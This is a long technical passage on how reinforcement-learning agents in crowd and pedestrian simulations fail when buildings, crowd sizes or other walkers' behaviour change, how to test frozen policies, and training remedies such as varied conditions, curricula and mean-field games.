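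Rare counterexamples have little effect because they hardly change the average reward. If 2 per cent of the training days in the station are holidays, an agent that avoids the east staircase on those days loses 20 seconds on each, or 0.4 seconds per trip on average. Training that gets within half a second of the best possible average may therefore leave the wrong rule in place. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that an agent can keep the wrong goal after such training, but they don't show how often this will happen.

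A cue can also come from the agent's own routine. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) trained agents in a maze where a green or purple signal at the start indicates which of two goals is correct. Agents see the signal only there but can remember it. A trained agent takes one path after a green signal and another after a purple one, so its location is enough to determine the correct goal and it no longer needs to remember the signal. The researchers then added a patch of ice that made agents slide from one path to the other. The agents' rewards fell because they could no longer pick the correct goal, even though every position they reached was also reachable in the original maze.

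A closed passage could have the same effect on a simulated pedestrian. Suppose an agent looks at the queue for the north exit as it enters a building. If the queue is long, it takes the east passage and leaves by the south exit. Otherwise it takes the west passage and leaves by the north exit. After enough training, the agent may choose its exit based on which passage it is in, and no longer on the queue. If the east passage is then closed, the agent has to take the west passage even when the queue is long, and it joins the queue because it is in that passage.

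*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) finds that the training method affects how easily such routines form. In three simple environments, agents coped better with unfamiliar paths when the size of each update depended on the action's *advantage* (how much better it did than expected) rather than its total expected reward. Using advantages does not fully prevent these routines, since the agents in the icy maze had trained with PPO, which normally uses them.

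The crowd examples here are inferences from these games and mazes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly notes that agents in communication networks can overfit to traffic patterns and to when users arrive. If an agent in a crowd relied on a misleading cue, an observer would see it move skilfully along a pointless detour. For example, it might avoid collisions and reach its exit, but take different staircases at 17:15 and 17:45 even though both are empty at both times. A researcher can also check which features affect the agent's estimates of future reward. Langosco and colleagues did this in CoinRun and found that the estimates rose near the end of the level, but removing the coin made no discernible difference.

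### Depending on others to make way

When agents train together, each learns how the others usually respond to it. Suppose two agents, each half a metre wide, are walking straight towards each other in a corridor. They can pass if each moves a quarter of a metre to the side. An agent that has trained only with others who also move aside may learn to move only that far. If it then meets somebody who is looking at a phone and doesn't move aside, they collide. At a door, agents that have learned to expect a gap between the people in front may jam when a less patient crowd leaves none.

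Research on robots shows how training can encourage this dependence. In *Robot Navigation in Constrained Pedestrian Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the simulated pedestrians follow ORCA, a hand-written rule for avoiding collisions, and the paper describes the result as approximating mutual collaboration between the pedestrians and the robot. *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Training Regimes for Social Robot Navigation* (2023) compares robots trained only among ORCA pedestrians with robots trained among more varied pedestrians. It notes that earlier work trained and tested robots in the same small, simple environment. Such a test would not reveal whether a robot depended on pedestrians making way.

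Changing the other walkers doesn't always cause problems. In *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026), a robot trained among pedestrians replayed from videos, with 82,880 recorded tracks. These pedestrians never reacted to it. The robot still performed well when the researchers replaced them with pedestrians that did react, controlled by either the social force model or a program that predicts human movement. But a robot trained among people who never make way has learned to do all the avoiding itself, so it should find more considerate people easier to avoid. This result is therefore weak evidence of how an agent trained among considerate walkers would cope with inconsiderate ones.

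Zhang and colleagues trained a single agent in an empty room, then used its policy for all 80 agents. This caused no serious problem with one exit, because everybody had to use it. With several exits, the agents went to the nearest one and could not switch if it became crowded. Zhang and colleagues call this the most important limitation of their model.

An agent's dependence on its training partners would show up where people meet, such as doorways and crossings. The agent would walk normally through an empty building and among copies of itself, but collide or get stuck when a researcher replaced some of the copies with walkers that follow a different rule. The researcher would have to keep the building and the number of people the same to rule out other explanations.

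### Habit and overfitting

Real pedestrians have habits too, so an agent that sticks to its old route might be realistic. Feuz and Allan cite research by Ozel, according to which people generally prefer paths they have used before, and add that people may keep using these paths despite congestion. Suau and colleagues compare their agents to someone who sets off for the supermarket on a Sunday but drives towards work instead.

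The comparison is reasonable for outdated estimates. A commuter who stopped using a corridor during building work may not try it again for weeks after the work ends, so a simulation in which everybody returns on the first day would overestimate how quickly people benefit from the improvement.

The comparison with people is less convincing for a memorised layout. Somebody who finds a wall where there used to be a door will look for another way out, whereas a frozen policy that relies on coordinates may keep steering the agent into the wall. People may also walk past an empty staircase out of habit, but unlike an agent with a frozen policy, they can notice their mistake and choose differently the next day.

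People's habits also vary, whereas copies of one policy share the same habit and may all crowd into one corridor. In a real crowd, some people would probably prefer a different corridor, and first-time visitors would have no preference.

A high reward in training doesn't show that an agent's habits are realistic, so they have to be checked against real people. A modeller who wants agents to have habits can include them deliberately, for example by giving agents different amounts of practice, as Feuz and Allan do. The modeller can then adjust the learning rate and the amount of exploration to match observations. If real commuters return to an improved corridor after about 10 trips, agents that need 40 are too slow to change.

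## Testing a trained crowd under changed conditions

Trained agents may rely on outdated estimates, memorised layouts, misleading cues or others making way. These faults can go unnoticed while the building and its crowd stay as they were in training, so a tester has to change something about them and watch what the agents do.

### One change at a time

The tester first records the training conditions: the layout and the width of each passage, the number of agents, when and where they started, where they were going, how other walkers behaved and what each agent perceived. Ranges are more useful than averages. If a policy trained with crowds of 50 to 200 agents, a test with 150 isn't a change in crowd size, even if the training average was 100.

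The tester then freezes the policy and runs it under the training conditions, with new random starting positions, to get the "before" figure. Scores from training can't be used because the agents were still exploring. If the tester removes the randomness from the agents' actions, they must also remove it in every later test, since a shared policy may need that randomness to divide a crowd between two corridors.

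After that, the tester changes one condition and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Example | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Width | One corridor loses half its width | The agents' learned congestion costs are out of date |
| Closure | Staff lock a door | The agents have memorised a route and can't find another |
| Demand | Twice as many people turn up | The agents can't cope with densities that were rare in training |
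| Arrival times | The same crowd arrives in 5 minutes instead of 20 | The agents expect congestion at fixed times |
| Destinations | Passengers head for a different platform | The agents have learned a path, not how to find a destination |
| Behaviour of others | One walker in five never steps aside | The agents rely on others to make way |

Testers combine changes only after trying each one separately. Otherwise, if a door closes and the crowd doubles in the same test, they can't tell which change caused a failure.

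Every test needs many simulation runs, because starting positions vary, and several training runs, because training involves chance. *TASC* (2026), a study of a service robot that moves among pedestrians, tests one saved version of the robot's policy in 10,000 simulated environments for each of three crowd sizes. It counts only the first run in each environment, because short runs restart sooner and would otherwise be overrepresented. The success rates are accurate to within one percentage point, but only for that version of the policy.

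Training the same design again can produce a policy with different weaknesses, which may not show until conditions change. In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained each of their robot policies three times. One of them, an earlier design called CrowdNav++, reached its goal in an average of 86.1 per cent of runs under training conditions, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points across the three trainings. When the pedestrians walked in groups, the average fell to 81.8 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 15.2 points.

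### Narrowing one corridor

Suppose builders narrow corridor A in the two-corridor example, so that each person in it adds 0.8 seconds to the trip instead of 0.4. Corridor A now takes 20 + 0.8x seconds, and corridor B still takes 30 + 0.2y.

The frozen policy keeps sending 50 people into each corridor. Those in A need 60 seconds and those in B need 40, for an average of 50. If the crowd trains again and reaches the new equal-time split, everybody needs 44 seconds. With x people in A, the two times are equal when 20 + 0.8x = 30 + 0.2 × (100 − x), so 30 people take A and 70 take B. If everybody always takes the route that is shorter when empty, all 100 go into A and need 100 seconds.

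| Crowd | Average before (seconds) | Average after (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy, 50 people in each corridor | 40 | 50 |
| Crowd retrained after the change | 40 | 44 |
| Everyone in corridor A | 60 | 100 |
| Everyone tosses a coin | 40.15 | 50.25 |
| Best split a planner could assign | 39.6 | 43.75 |

Whether the frozen policy looks successful depends on which row the tester compares it with. It takes half as long as the crowd that ignores congestion, but 25 per cent longer than it did before the change. Of the ten extra seconds, four are due to the narrower corridor and would remain after retraining, and the other six are due to the outdated split. After the change, the policy's training saves only a quarter of a second compared with the coin-tossers.

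Comparing the frozen policy with a retrained crowd is the most informative test, because it shows how much of a drop in performance comes from a harder building and how much from a worse policy. It also takes the most work, and retraining may fail to reach the equal-time split, which would make the frozen policy look better than it should.

Doubling the crowd to 200 people, with half going each way, raises the average time from 40 to 55 seconds, a larger increase than narrowing the corridor caused. But a retrained crowd would still average 53.3 seconds, so less than two seconds of the increase comes from the frozen policy and the rest comes from having twice as many people.

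When both changes happen together, the crowd averages 75 seconds with the frozen policy and 60 seconds after retraining. Keeping the old split adds 15 seconds, about twice the sum of the 6 and 1.7 seconds it adds when the changes happen separately. A policy that passes a test of each change alone may therefore fail when both happen together.

### What an average can hide

Suppose corridor A keeps its original width, corridor B closes, and the frozen policy still sends half the crowd to B. The 50 people in A still arrive after 40 seconds, but the other 50 never arrive. The average travel time among those who arrive is still 40 seconds. A retrained crowd would all go through A and take 60 seconds, so the frozen policy scores better on this measure even though it strands half the crowd.

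Robot studies commonly average travel time over successful runs only. Li, Guo and Li (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, tested CrowdNav++ before and after sending a stream of pedestrians across the robot's path. Its success rate fell from 87.6 to 60.6 per cent, but its average time also fell, from 14.0 to 13.0 seconds. Many of the runs that would have taken longest probably ended in collisions and so dropped out of the average. A tester should always report how many agents never arrive, and separate those that collided from those that got stuck or ran out of time.

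The slowest arrivals also matter, especially in an evacuation. After corridor A narrows, the crowd takes 50 seconds on average under the frozen policy, but the half in A takes 60 seconds and the half in B takes 40. The people in B would take 44 seconds if everyone had retrained. A tester who timed only corridor B would notice no change. The time by which 95 per cent of the whole crowd has arrived is harder to distort, as long as the crowd total includes people who never arrive.

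Peak density can show dangerous crowding that travel times miss. If corridor A is 30 metres long and narrows from 2 metres wide to 1, the density with 50 people inside at once rises from 0.8 to 1.7 people per square metre. With the retrained crowd, 30 people would be inside and the density would be 1 person per square metre. If everyone chose A, it would be 3.3.

A tester can also measure how long the crowd takes to recover. A crowd with a frozen policy that ignores live information never recovers. Suppose the agents keep learning, and each day one person switches out of the slower corridor for every two seconds of difference between the corridors' travel times. After the narrowing, the number of people in corridor A falls from 50 to 40 and then to 35, and the average trip falls from 50 seconds to 46 and then to 44.75. By the second day, the average trip is within a second of what it would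 be under the new best habit.

Recovery can also happen within a single run. The robots that Li and colleagues tested draw an area around each pedestrian's predicted position that should contain the person nine times out of ten. The area grows when predictions fail and shrinks when they succeed. In the crossing stream, the circular areas of an earlier design contained the person 88 per cent of the time at the 10th time step, 52 per cent at the 40th and 91 per cent at the 80th. The average over the whole run, 77 per cent, shows neither the drop nor the recovery. The recovery came with larger areas, which had grown from an average of 0.1 to 2.1 square metres and left the robot less room to move.

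### Moving the congestion but not the walls

An agent that avoids a crowded staircase may be responding to the crowd or to the staircase. To find out which, the tester moves the crowd elsewhere and checks whether the agent still avoids the staircase.

Suppose an agent can see two staircases. In training, the east one was always jammed, and the agent went west on 90 per cent of its trips. The tester now moves the crowd to the west staircase and keeps the building, the clock and the number of people the same. Walkers with fixed instructions work best as the crowd, because they stay where the tester wants them. If the agent now goes west on only 10 per cent of its trips, it is responding to density. If it still goes west on 85 per cent, it is choosing almost entirely by location, or by something else that stayed the same, such as the time. Repeating the test with the clock set to another hour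 separates those two explanations. A run with both staircases empty shows which one the agent prefers when there is no crowd to avoid.

The agent must be able to see both staircases when it chooses. If it can't, going west is a sensible guess based on experience, and the test doesn't measure how the agent would respond to a crowd it can see.

Many agents will use both memory and sight, so the result of a test also depends on the size of the crowd. In the earlier example of Feuz and Allan's method, 30 slow walkers added 0.045 to the cost of a route, enough to outweigh a stored difference of 0.04 between two routes. Outweighing a difference of 0.1 would take about 67 slow walkers, so a tester who tried only 30 might wrongly conclude that the agent ignored the crowd. Adding people gradually and noting when the agent changes its route gives a better idea of how strongly it relies on memory.

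Langosco and colleagues used the same logic when they moved the coin in CoinRun and left the rest of the game unchanged. The closest crowd experiment is Martínez Gil's two-exit test, in which agents returned to the near exit once its queue had cleared, though the congestion never moved to the other exit.

### Running small-group policies in large crowds

The largest set of tests on frozen crowd policies concerns the number of agents. Besides the two-exit test described earlier, Martinez-Gil and colleagues copied policies from small groups into larger crowds in four other scenarios:

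- two groups on either side of a wall, swapping places through one door
- the same swap with two doors
- four groups meeting at a crossing
- agents in an open space, each heading for its own goal

The table shows the percentage of agents that reached their goals within the step limit. The last column shows the percentage of runs at the original size in which every agent did.

| Scenario | Agents in training | Original size | 10 times as many | 100 times as many | Runs in which all arrived |
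|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near and far exit | 23 | 98.6 | 79.1 | 5.7 | 72.3 |
| Swap through one door | 20 | 75.5 | 56.6 | 4.7 | 3 |
| Swap through two doors | 8 | 90.8 | 42.6 | 17.4 | 48 |
| Four-way crossing | 12 | 87.8 | 79.9 | 15.9 | 20 |
| Open space | 15 | 93.5 | 80.2 | 93.0 | 41 |

(For the single door at the original size, the paper prints 87.75 per cent, but its counts, 1,509 arrivals out of 2,000, give 75.5.)

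Martinez-Gil and colleagues call the policies robust to a tenfold increase. That is fair for the crossing and the open space, but with two doors more than half the agents failed. In the two-exit scenario, each agent had a 98.6 per cent chance of arriving, yet at least one agent failed to arrive in more than a quarter of runs (last column). Independent failures would produce this result, since 0.986 to the power of 23 is 0.72. With the same chance per agent, a crowd of 230 would all arrive in only about 4 per cent of runs, even if the larger crowd made walking no harder.

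The groups often kept their collective patterns even when individual agents got stuck. With two doors, the training groups had learned to use one door each, which avoids head-on meetings. With 800 agents, each group still chose its own door, but some agents got caught in repetitive movements near the corners, and only 17.4 per cent of all agents arrived. At the crossing, the training groups had learned to move round the centre as if at a roundabout. With 120 agents, the outer ones still did this, but a few were trapped in the middle until the others had left. Someone who saw only a picture of the crowd, or a map of where it walked, would overestimate how well the policies had transferred.

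In the single-door scenario with 20 agents, one group usually waited until all of the other group had passed. With 200 agents, the pressure at the door pushed agents into any gap, and the direction of flow alternated more often.

It is hard to say how much of the decline came from the policies themselves, because Martinez-Gil and colleagues didn't train a new policy in the large crowds or run a hand-written one there for comparison. Some agents may simply have run out of time, as at the two exits.

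Changing the crowd size also tests agents less than it seems to, because an agent that perceives only its nearest neighbours can't tell 230 people from 23. It can detect only that its neighbours are closer together or in its way for longer. If the space grows along with the crowd, as it did in the hundredfold tests, density may hardly change. This may be why the agents in the open did better in those tests than in the tenfold ones. Martinez-Gil and colleagues had also moved some goals to sides of the space that had no goals in training, so this scenario tested new directions as well as a new crowd size.

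If a test raises only the density, the doors stay in the same places and the building is still filled with copies of the same policies. The test therefore doesn't show what happens if the usual bottleneck moves or the other walkers follow a different rule. Ruprecht and colleagues tested 450 agents in scenarios that differed from those in training, but they didn't test them among walkers that followed a different rule.

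### Unfamiliar pedestrians in robot studies

Most tests that change the behaviour of other walkers come from robot navigation. Their success rates don't apply to crowds, because the robot is usually the only learner among pedestrians who follow hand-written rules, and a single touch counts as a failure. People leaving a stadium brush against each other all the time. But the tests show how a frozen policy responds when only the behaviour of the people around it changes.

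In *Motion Planning Among Dynamic, Decision-Making Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Everett, Chen and How aimed to train robots without assuming that others follow any particular rule. In their fuller account, *Collision Avoidance in Pedestrian-Rich Environments with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), they trained the policy in groups of two to ten simulated robots. Some of the others used the policy being trained, some stood still and some didn't cooperate. They then ran ten tests with 40 robots, all using the finished policy, which again changed the number of robots more than their behaviour. Across the ten tests, 395 of 400 robots reached their goals, four collided and one got stuck.

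Everett and colleagues also tested an earlier policy that perceives its surroundings by laser and had trained only with robots of one size. In tests with four robots, increasing their radius from 0.2 to 0.5 metres raised the share of failed runs from 14 to 71 per cent. Larger robots have less room, but that explains only a little of the increase, because failures with the hand-written rule ORCA rose only from 7 to 12 per cent. Everett and colleagues' own policy had trained with radii from 0.2 to 0.8 metres, and its failures rose from 0 to 1 per cent. They used another group's implementation of the laser policy, which performed worse than the policy's original developers had reported.

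Yao and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a policy can depend on others making way. They trained one set of robots among pedestrians who avoided them and another among pedestrians who ignored them, then tested each set with both kinds of pedestrian.

| Pedestrians in training | Pedestrians in the test | Success (%) | Collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the robot | Avoid the robot | 99.1 | 0.9 |
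| Avoid the robot | Ignore the robot | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| Ignore the robot | Ignore the robot | 96.9 | 2.9 |
| Ignore the robot | Avoid the robot | 99.9 | 0.1 |

The room and the number of people stayed the same, so the change in the crowd's behaviour caused the collisions. The robots trained among considerate people scored better under their own training conditions. A tester who looked only at those scores would have picked the policy that fails in half of its encounters with inconsiderate crowds.

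The direction of the change also matters. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) trains a robot among pedestrians who can't see it and tests it among pedestrians who can, which is the easier direction, as the last row of the table shows. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) uses a harder test. It trains robots only in a circle where people cross to the opposite side, then tests them without retraining in three new traffic patterns, with pedestrians who respond to them strongly, moderately or weakly. The paper's own method had the highest success rate in the new patterns, and none of its runs there timed out.

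Yao and colleagues changed the pedestrians in three other ways. All the robots had trained in a 12-by-12-metre space among 20 people who followed ORCA and ignored the robot. In one test, a fifth of the people could walk at up to 2 metres per second. In another, everyone followed the social force model, and in the third, people walked in tight groups. A year later, Li and colleagues tested the same method under three harder changes in a very similar setting. The table gives success rates, with collision rates in brackets, both as percentages.

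| Study and condition | ORCA | CrowdNav++ | Yao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues: as in training | 67.8 (27.5) | 86.1 (13.8) | 96.9 (2.9) |
| Some people rushing | 60.3 (35.0) | 73.2 (26.7) | 87.2 (12.8) |
| Social force pedestrians | 92.6 (4.9) | 92.5 (7.5) | 99.0 (1.0) |
| People in groups | 49.4 (46.7) | 81.8 (18.1) | 94.1 (5.7) |
| Li and colleagues: as in training | 64.5 (31.3) | 87.6 (12.4) | 97.3 (2.7) |
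| Stream crossing the robot's path | 16.2 (29.8) | 60.6 (39.4) | 70.6 (26.8) |
| Two streams merging | 32.6 (42.6) | 62.2 (35.1) | 77.4 (19.9) |
| Most people speeding up mid-run | 48.0 (51.3) | 53.9 (45.8) | 69.8 (30.1) |

An unfamiliar crowd can be easier to navigate than the one a policy trained on. All the learned policies did better when the pedestrians switched from ORCA to the social force model. ORCA was also one of the three navigation methods in the table, and it improved the most. Since it has no training to overfit, this shows that the task had become easier. In Yao and colleagues' plots, social force pedestrians turn more gently and keep further apart, which may explain why. But in *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance* (2026), where a robot has to follow a particular person through a crowd, most methods succeeded less often when all the pedestrians used the social force model.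 Without a baseline that needs no training, a tester can't separate the difficulty of the new crowd from the effect of the policy not having trained on it.

The two studies also show how much a method's results depend on which changes researchers choose to test. Yao and colleagues' method scored about 97 per cent under training conditions in both studies. When conditions changed, it lost at most 10 percentage points in Yao and colleagues' own tests, but 20 to 28 in those of Li and colleagues, whose own method lost 13 to 22.

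The cause of the largest drops isn't certain, because people in the crossing stream came from new directions and also walked faster, at about 1.8 metres per second compared with about 1 in training. Running the same stream at the training speed would show how much of the drop comes from the change of direction alone.

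## Training agents to cope with change

The robots that Yao and colleagues trained among inconsiderate pedestrians also did well among considerate ones, so the right training conditions can protect a policy against some changes. Developers can also give agents more information about the crowd or let them keep learning after training. Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from new maps and starting positions, and very little comes from congestion that has moved.

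### Varying the training conditions

The simplest remedy is to include the change in training. Suppose corridor A in the two-corridor example has its normal width in half of the training runs and its reduced width in the other half. The trip through A takes 20 + 0.4x seconds at normal width and 20 + 0.8x at reduced width, while B always takes 30 + 0.2y. If the agents can't tell which width they will find, they need one split between the corridors that works reasonably well for both widths.

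With x of the 100 people in A, the group's total travel time is 0.6x² − 50x + 5,000 seconds at normal width and x² − 50x + 5,000 at reduced width. The average of the two is 0.8x² − 50x + 5,000, which is lowest at x = 31.25.

| People in corridor A | Normal width (seconds) | Reduced width (seconds) | Average (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, learned at normal width only | 40 | 50 | 45 |
| 31, the best single split | 40.3 | 44.1 | 42.2 |
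| 42 or 25, the best split for each width | 39.6 | 43.75 | 41.7 |

Varied training can therefore save 2.8 seconds per trip, and seeing the width before choosing saves another half a second. Both figures assume that a planner decides how to split the people. If each agent instead minimised its own average time, 37 people would end up in A and the average trip would take 42.5 seconds, or 42 if agents could see the width, so seeing the width would still save about half a second.

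The gap is small because a split can be several people off without adding much time. It is much larger if staff close corridor A in half of the runs. The only fixed split that gets everyone out every time sends all 100 people through B, which takes 50 seconds. Agents that can see whether A is open average 44.8 seconds. With varied training, agents can learn a good compromise between a wide corridor and a narrow one, but no split is a good compromise when the corridor may be closed, so agents need to observe whether it is open.

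The developer also has to decide how often each condition occurs. If corridor A is narrow in only one run in ten, the best single split sends 39 people there, and the average trip when A is narrow takes 45.7 seconds instead of 44.1.

Varied training can even make a policy worse at handling changes that the training didn't include. Suppose corridor A keeps its normal width and B narrows instead, so that each person in B adds 0.4 seconds. The crowd that trained with both widths of A still sends 69 people into B and averages 49.8 seconds. The crowd that never trained for any change sends 50 and averages 45.

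More variety also takes more training, as it did for Cobbe and colleagues' agents in the mazes.

### Training in stages

Agents that face every difficulty in their first training run may learn nothing, because they rarely reach the goal. *Curriculum learning* starts with easy tasks and adds difficulties one at a time. In *Pedestrian Simulation with Reinforcement Learning*, Vizzari and Cecconello (2022) used it to train a single policy for many buildings. They wanted to avoid retraining for every design, partly because a planner can't fairly compare two designs if the pedestrians in them follow different policies.

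Each agent senses its surroundings up to 10 metres away instead of receiving map coordinates. It does this along 23 directions, which are closer together straight ahead. It can tell walls from people and perceives people's speed and direction. It also detects markers the modeller has placed in doorways and bends as intermediate targets. Three times a second, the agent adjusts its speed and turns by up to 20 degrees.

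| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching the final target | +6 |
| Reaching a new intermediate target | +0.5 |
| Returning to an earlier intermediate target | −1 |
| Having no target in sight | −0.5 |
| Being within 0.6 metres of a person | −0.5 |
| Being within 1 metre of a person | −0.005 |
| Being within 1.4 metres of a person | −0.001 |
| Being within 0.6 metres of a wall | −0.5 |
| Each step | −0.0001 |
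| Running out of time | −6 |

If these penalties apply at every decision, an agent loses 1.5 for spending one second very close to somebody, as much as it gains by reaching three new intermediate targets. It loses only 0.018 for waiting a minute. Discounting gives the agent a stronger incentive to hurry, because with a factor of 0.99 per decision, arriving a minute later reduces the value of the final bonus from 6 to about 1.

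The curriculum has 11 environments, each 20 metres square. Agents start by walking towards a target and end with two groups meeting at a crowded door. They move on once enough of them have trained and their average reward, leaving out the best and worst tenth, passes a threshold. Vizzari and Cecconello found that agents could learn some environments faster by training only there, but the resulting policies didn't work in all the others. The curriculum had a similar problem, because later training overwrote what agents had learned earlier. The researchers therefore added a final round of retraining in eight of the 11 environments. Training up to that round took about 37 minutes on a PC.

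Vizzari and Cecconello then tried the policy in four new layouts. The agents handled sharp bends and merging streams without much trouble. They also got through a room with two doors, although they had never had to choose between intermediate targets in training. One test had fewer people at a two-way door than in training. This can be harder because people may not see each other until the last moment, but the agents slowed down and mostly kept right. The researchers judged these results by eye. They also didn't compare the curriculum with a random order of the same environments, so it is unclear how much the order contributed.

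In buildings 50 metres square, with larger rooms and 60 agents in each lecture hall, a few agents usually walked in circles and never found the door. Adding two large environments to the curriculum solved this and also reduced jams at the doors. Because the new environments were designed to fix this particular failure, the improvement doesn't show how the agents would cope with another unfamiliar building.

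The tests also involved little congestion. The published speed measurements cover at most about six people in the 25 square metres around a door, far below the densities at which flow peaks. Vizzari and Cecconello say their software is unsuited to dense crowds.

Vizzari, Briola and Cecconello (2023), in *Curriculum–Based Reinforcement Learning for Pedestrian Simulation*, applied the approach to wayfinding. Their agent has to visit several places before leaving, like a shopper with a list. Markers at the passages indicate which places lie beyond. The reward is similar to the earlier one but adds 1 point for each place visited and subtracts 3 if the agent leaves before visiting them all.

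After training in 12 environments, with a final round in four of them, the agent completed two unfamiliar maps, a cross-shaped building and a small supermarket. Its paths were longer than those of a conventional route planner that knew the coordinates of every stop, but they had smoother bends and stayed further from walls.

The reward contains no term for other pedestrians, and only one agent was in the building at a time, so the study tests new maps but not new congestion. The agent also relies on correct signs. If staff closed a passage without updating its marker, the agent would probably keep heading for it.

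Repairing a policy like this takes a lot of work. Vizzari and colleagues point out that nobody can identify which part of the finished policy came from which environment. If the agent fails in a new building, the developer has to guess which lesson was missing, add it and repeat the whole training.

### Agents that recognise what they see

Signposts and markers have to be added by hand. In *CrowdVLA* (Hwang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), agents instead look at images of the scene. The policy is a *vision-language model*, a neural network already trained on many images and texts that can recognise things such as a crosswalk. Each agent receives an image from a camera just behind it, its destination, the time remaining and the positions of its group. It then chooses one of 64 movements, each lasting 0.8 seconds and taken from recordings of real people.

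Hwang and colleagues trained CrowdVLA without reinforcement learning, by having it predict the movements in 15,635 recorded examples. They also simulated movements that the recorded people had not made and turned the outcomes, such as collisions or stepping into the road, into 359,473 questions and answers. This gave the model examples of mistakes, which are rare in recordings of real crowds.

Hwang and colleagues tested the method in two scenes that they kept out of training. The table compares its results in those scenes with those of CCP, which uses reinforcement learning, and GBM, a hand-written method that steers by simulated vision.

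| Scene and measure | GBM | CCP | CrowdVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zara01: agents reaching their goals (%) | 94.2 | 98.0 | 100 |
| Zara01: rate of entering forbidden areas (%) | 8.5 | 18.0 | 5.9 |
| Zara01: error in the next movement (metres) | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| ETH-Hotel: agents reaching their goals (%) | 98.2 | 78.8 | 99.1 |
| ETH-Hotel: rate of entering forbidden areas (%) | 7.5 | 17.3 | 3.9 |
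| ETH-Hotel: error in the next movement (metres) | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

Zara01 is a weak test of unfamiliar places, because it shows the same shopping street as Zara2, one of the three training scenes. ETH-Hotel shows a different place, where CrowdVLA predicted the next movement only slightly better than the hand-written method. CrowdVLA kept more of its advantage in reaching goals and staying out of forbidden areas.

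In a simulated hallway, agents trained without the questions about mistakes entered forbidden areas at a rate of 27.8 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent for the full model.

Hwang and colleagues also show agents passing through narrow gaps and coping with blocked views and changes in height, none of which occurred in training. Agents failed near transparent glass, which they mistook for open space. Hwang and colleagues did not test what happens when a usual bottleneck moves or demand suddenly rises. A model of this kind might recognise a barrier or read a "closed" sign, but that alone would not reveal the length of a queue around the corner. Such a model also needs far more computing power than a small policy network, and simulating thousands of agents remains difficult.

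### Giving agents a picture of the whole crowd

An agent could avoid unusual congestion if it knew where everyone was. But a list of 10,000 positions is hard to learn from. *Mean-field games* replace the list with the share of people in each place. They assume that all agents are alike and so numerous that one agent's choice doesn't change the shares.

In the two-corridor example, p is the share of people in corridor A. A trip takes 20 + 40p seconds through A and 30 + 20 × (1 − p) seconds through B, and the two times are equal at p = 0.5, as before. With 100 walkers, someone who switches adds 0.4 seconds to the trip if they move to A, or 0.2 seconds if they move to B. The approximation ignores this, which is reasonable for a large crowd but less so for four people at a door.

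*Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* (2026) explains that this helps because each agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem as long as the crowd's movements stay fixed. The difficult part is finding a policy that is also the best response to the crowd movements that result when every agent uses it.

Earlier methods usually found a policy for only one starting distribution. Perrin, Laurière and colleagues (2021) warn in *Generalization in Mean Field Games by Learning Master Policies* that in an evacuation, such a policy could cause unforeseen congestion if people start somewhere else. They instead trained a *master policy*, which takes the crowd's current distribution and the agent's own position as inputs. It is meant to be the best response from any starting distribution.

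In each round of training, the program finds the best policy against the average crowd movements so far, simulates a crowd that uses this policy, and adds the result to the average. Every round does this for several starting distributions.

Perrin and colleagues measure success by *exploitability*, the reward one agent could gain by changing its policy while everyone else keeps theirs. For example, if corridor A narrows and the crowd still splits evenly between A and B, the average trip takes 50 seconds. A single agent that always took B would need only 40, so the exploitability is 10 seconds. It is zero when the crowd splits so that both corridors take the same time.

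In one experiment, agents on a grid of 256 cells earned more reward near a bar in the middle and less in crowded cells. A master policy was trained on varied starting distributions of the crowd, with the crowd's distribution as an input. It was then tested on unfamiliar starting distributions, which were either random or similar in shape to those in training. It did better than policies specialised for other starting distributions. It also did better than a policy trained by the same method without the crowd's distribution as an input, so varied training alone doesn't explain the result. The map stayed the same in all the tests.

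*Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games with Common Noise* (Wu, Lauriere and colleagues, 2025) introduces a faster method. Instead of averaging past policies, it adds up each action's estimated values over all rounds of training and trains a single network to reproduce the sum. The table shows exploitability (lower is better) from unfamiliar starting distributions.

| Task | Wu and colleagues' method without crowd input | Perrin and colleagues' method | Wu and colleagues' full method |
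|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading out in one room | 163.4 | 84.8 | 78.2 |
| Spreading out in four rooms | 159.7 | 72.7 | 60.0 |
| Getting close to a bar | 61.7 | 40.1 | 22.1 |
| Gathering at the crowd's centre | 0 | 22.8 | 8.2 |

Information about the crowd helped agents in the first three tasks. In the last task, agents without that information could simply learn to meet at a fixed spot, and the extra input made learning harder.

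All the methods performed worse on unfamiliar starting distributions than on those used in training, which Wu and colleagues attribute to overfitting and too little training data. They had trained on five distributions. With 30, their original network had difficulty learning them all, and they needed one with four times as many units in each layer.

In another test, new people joined a crowd of 500 partway through a run. The crowd still spread out evenly after 200 joined, but not after 2,500 did. Too little time was left, and the policy had learned only from crowds that started in one area and spread out. The same problem could occur at a station where several full trains arrive late.

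In another test, the bar could close at random partway through. The policy received a signal when this happened and had trained with such closures, so the result doesn't show how it would handle an event missing from its inputs.

For crowd simulation, the biggest weakness of both studies is that crowding reduces an agent's reward but not its speed. Agents pass through a packed cell as quickly as an empty one, so no queue can form at a door, and agents learn to avoid discomfort rather than delay.

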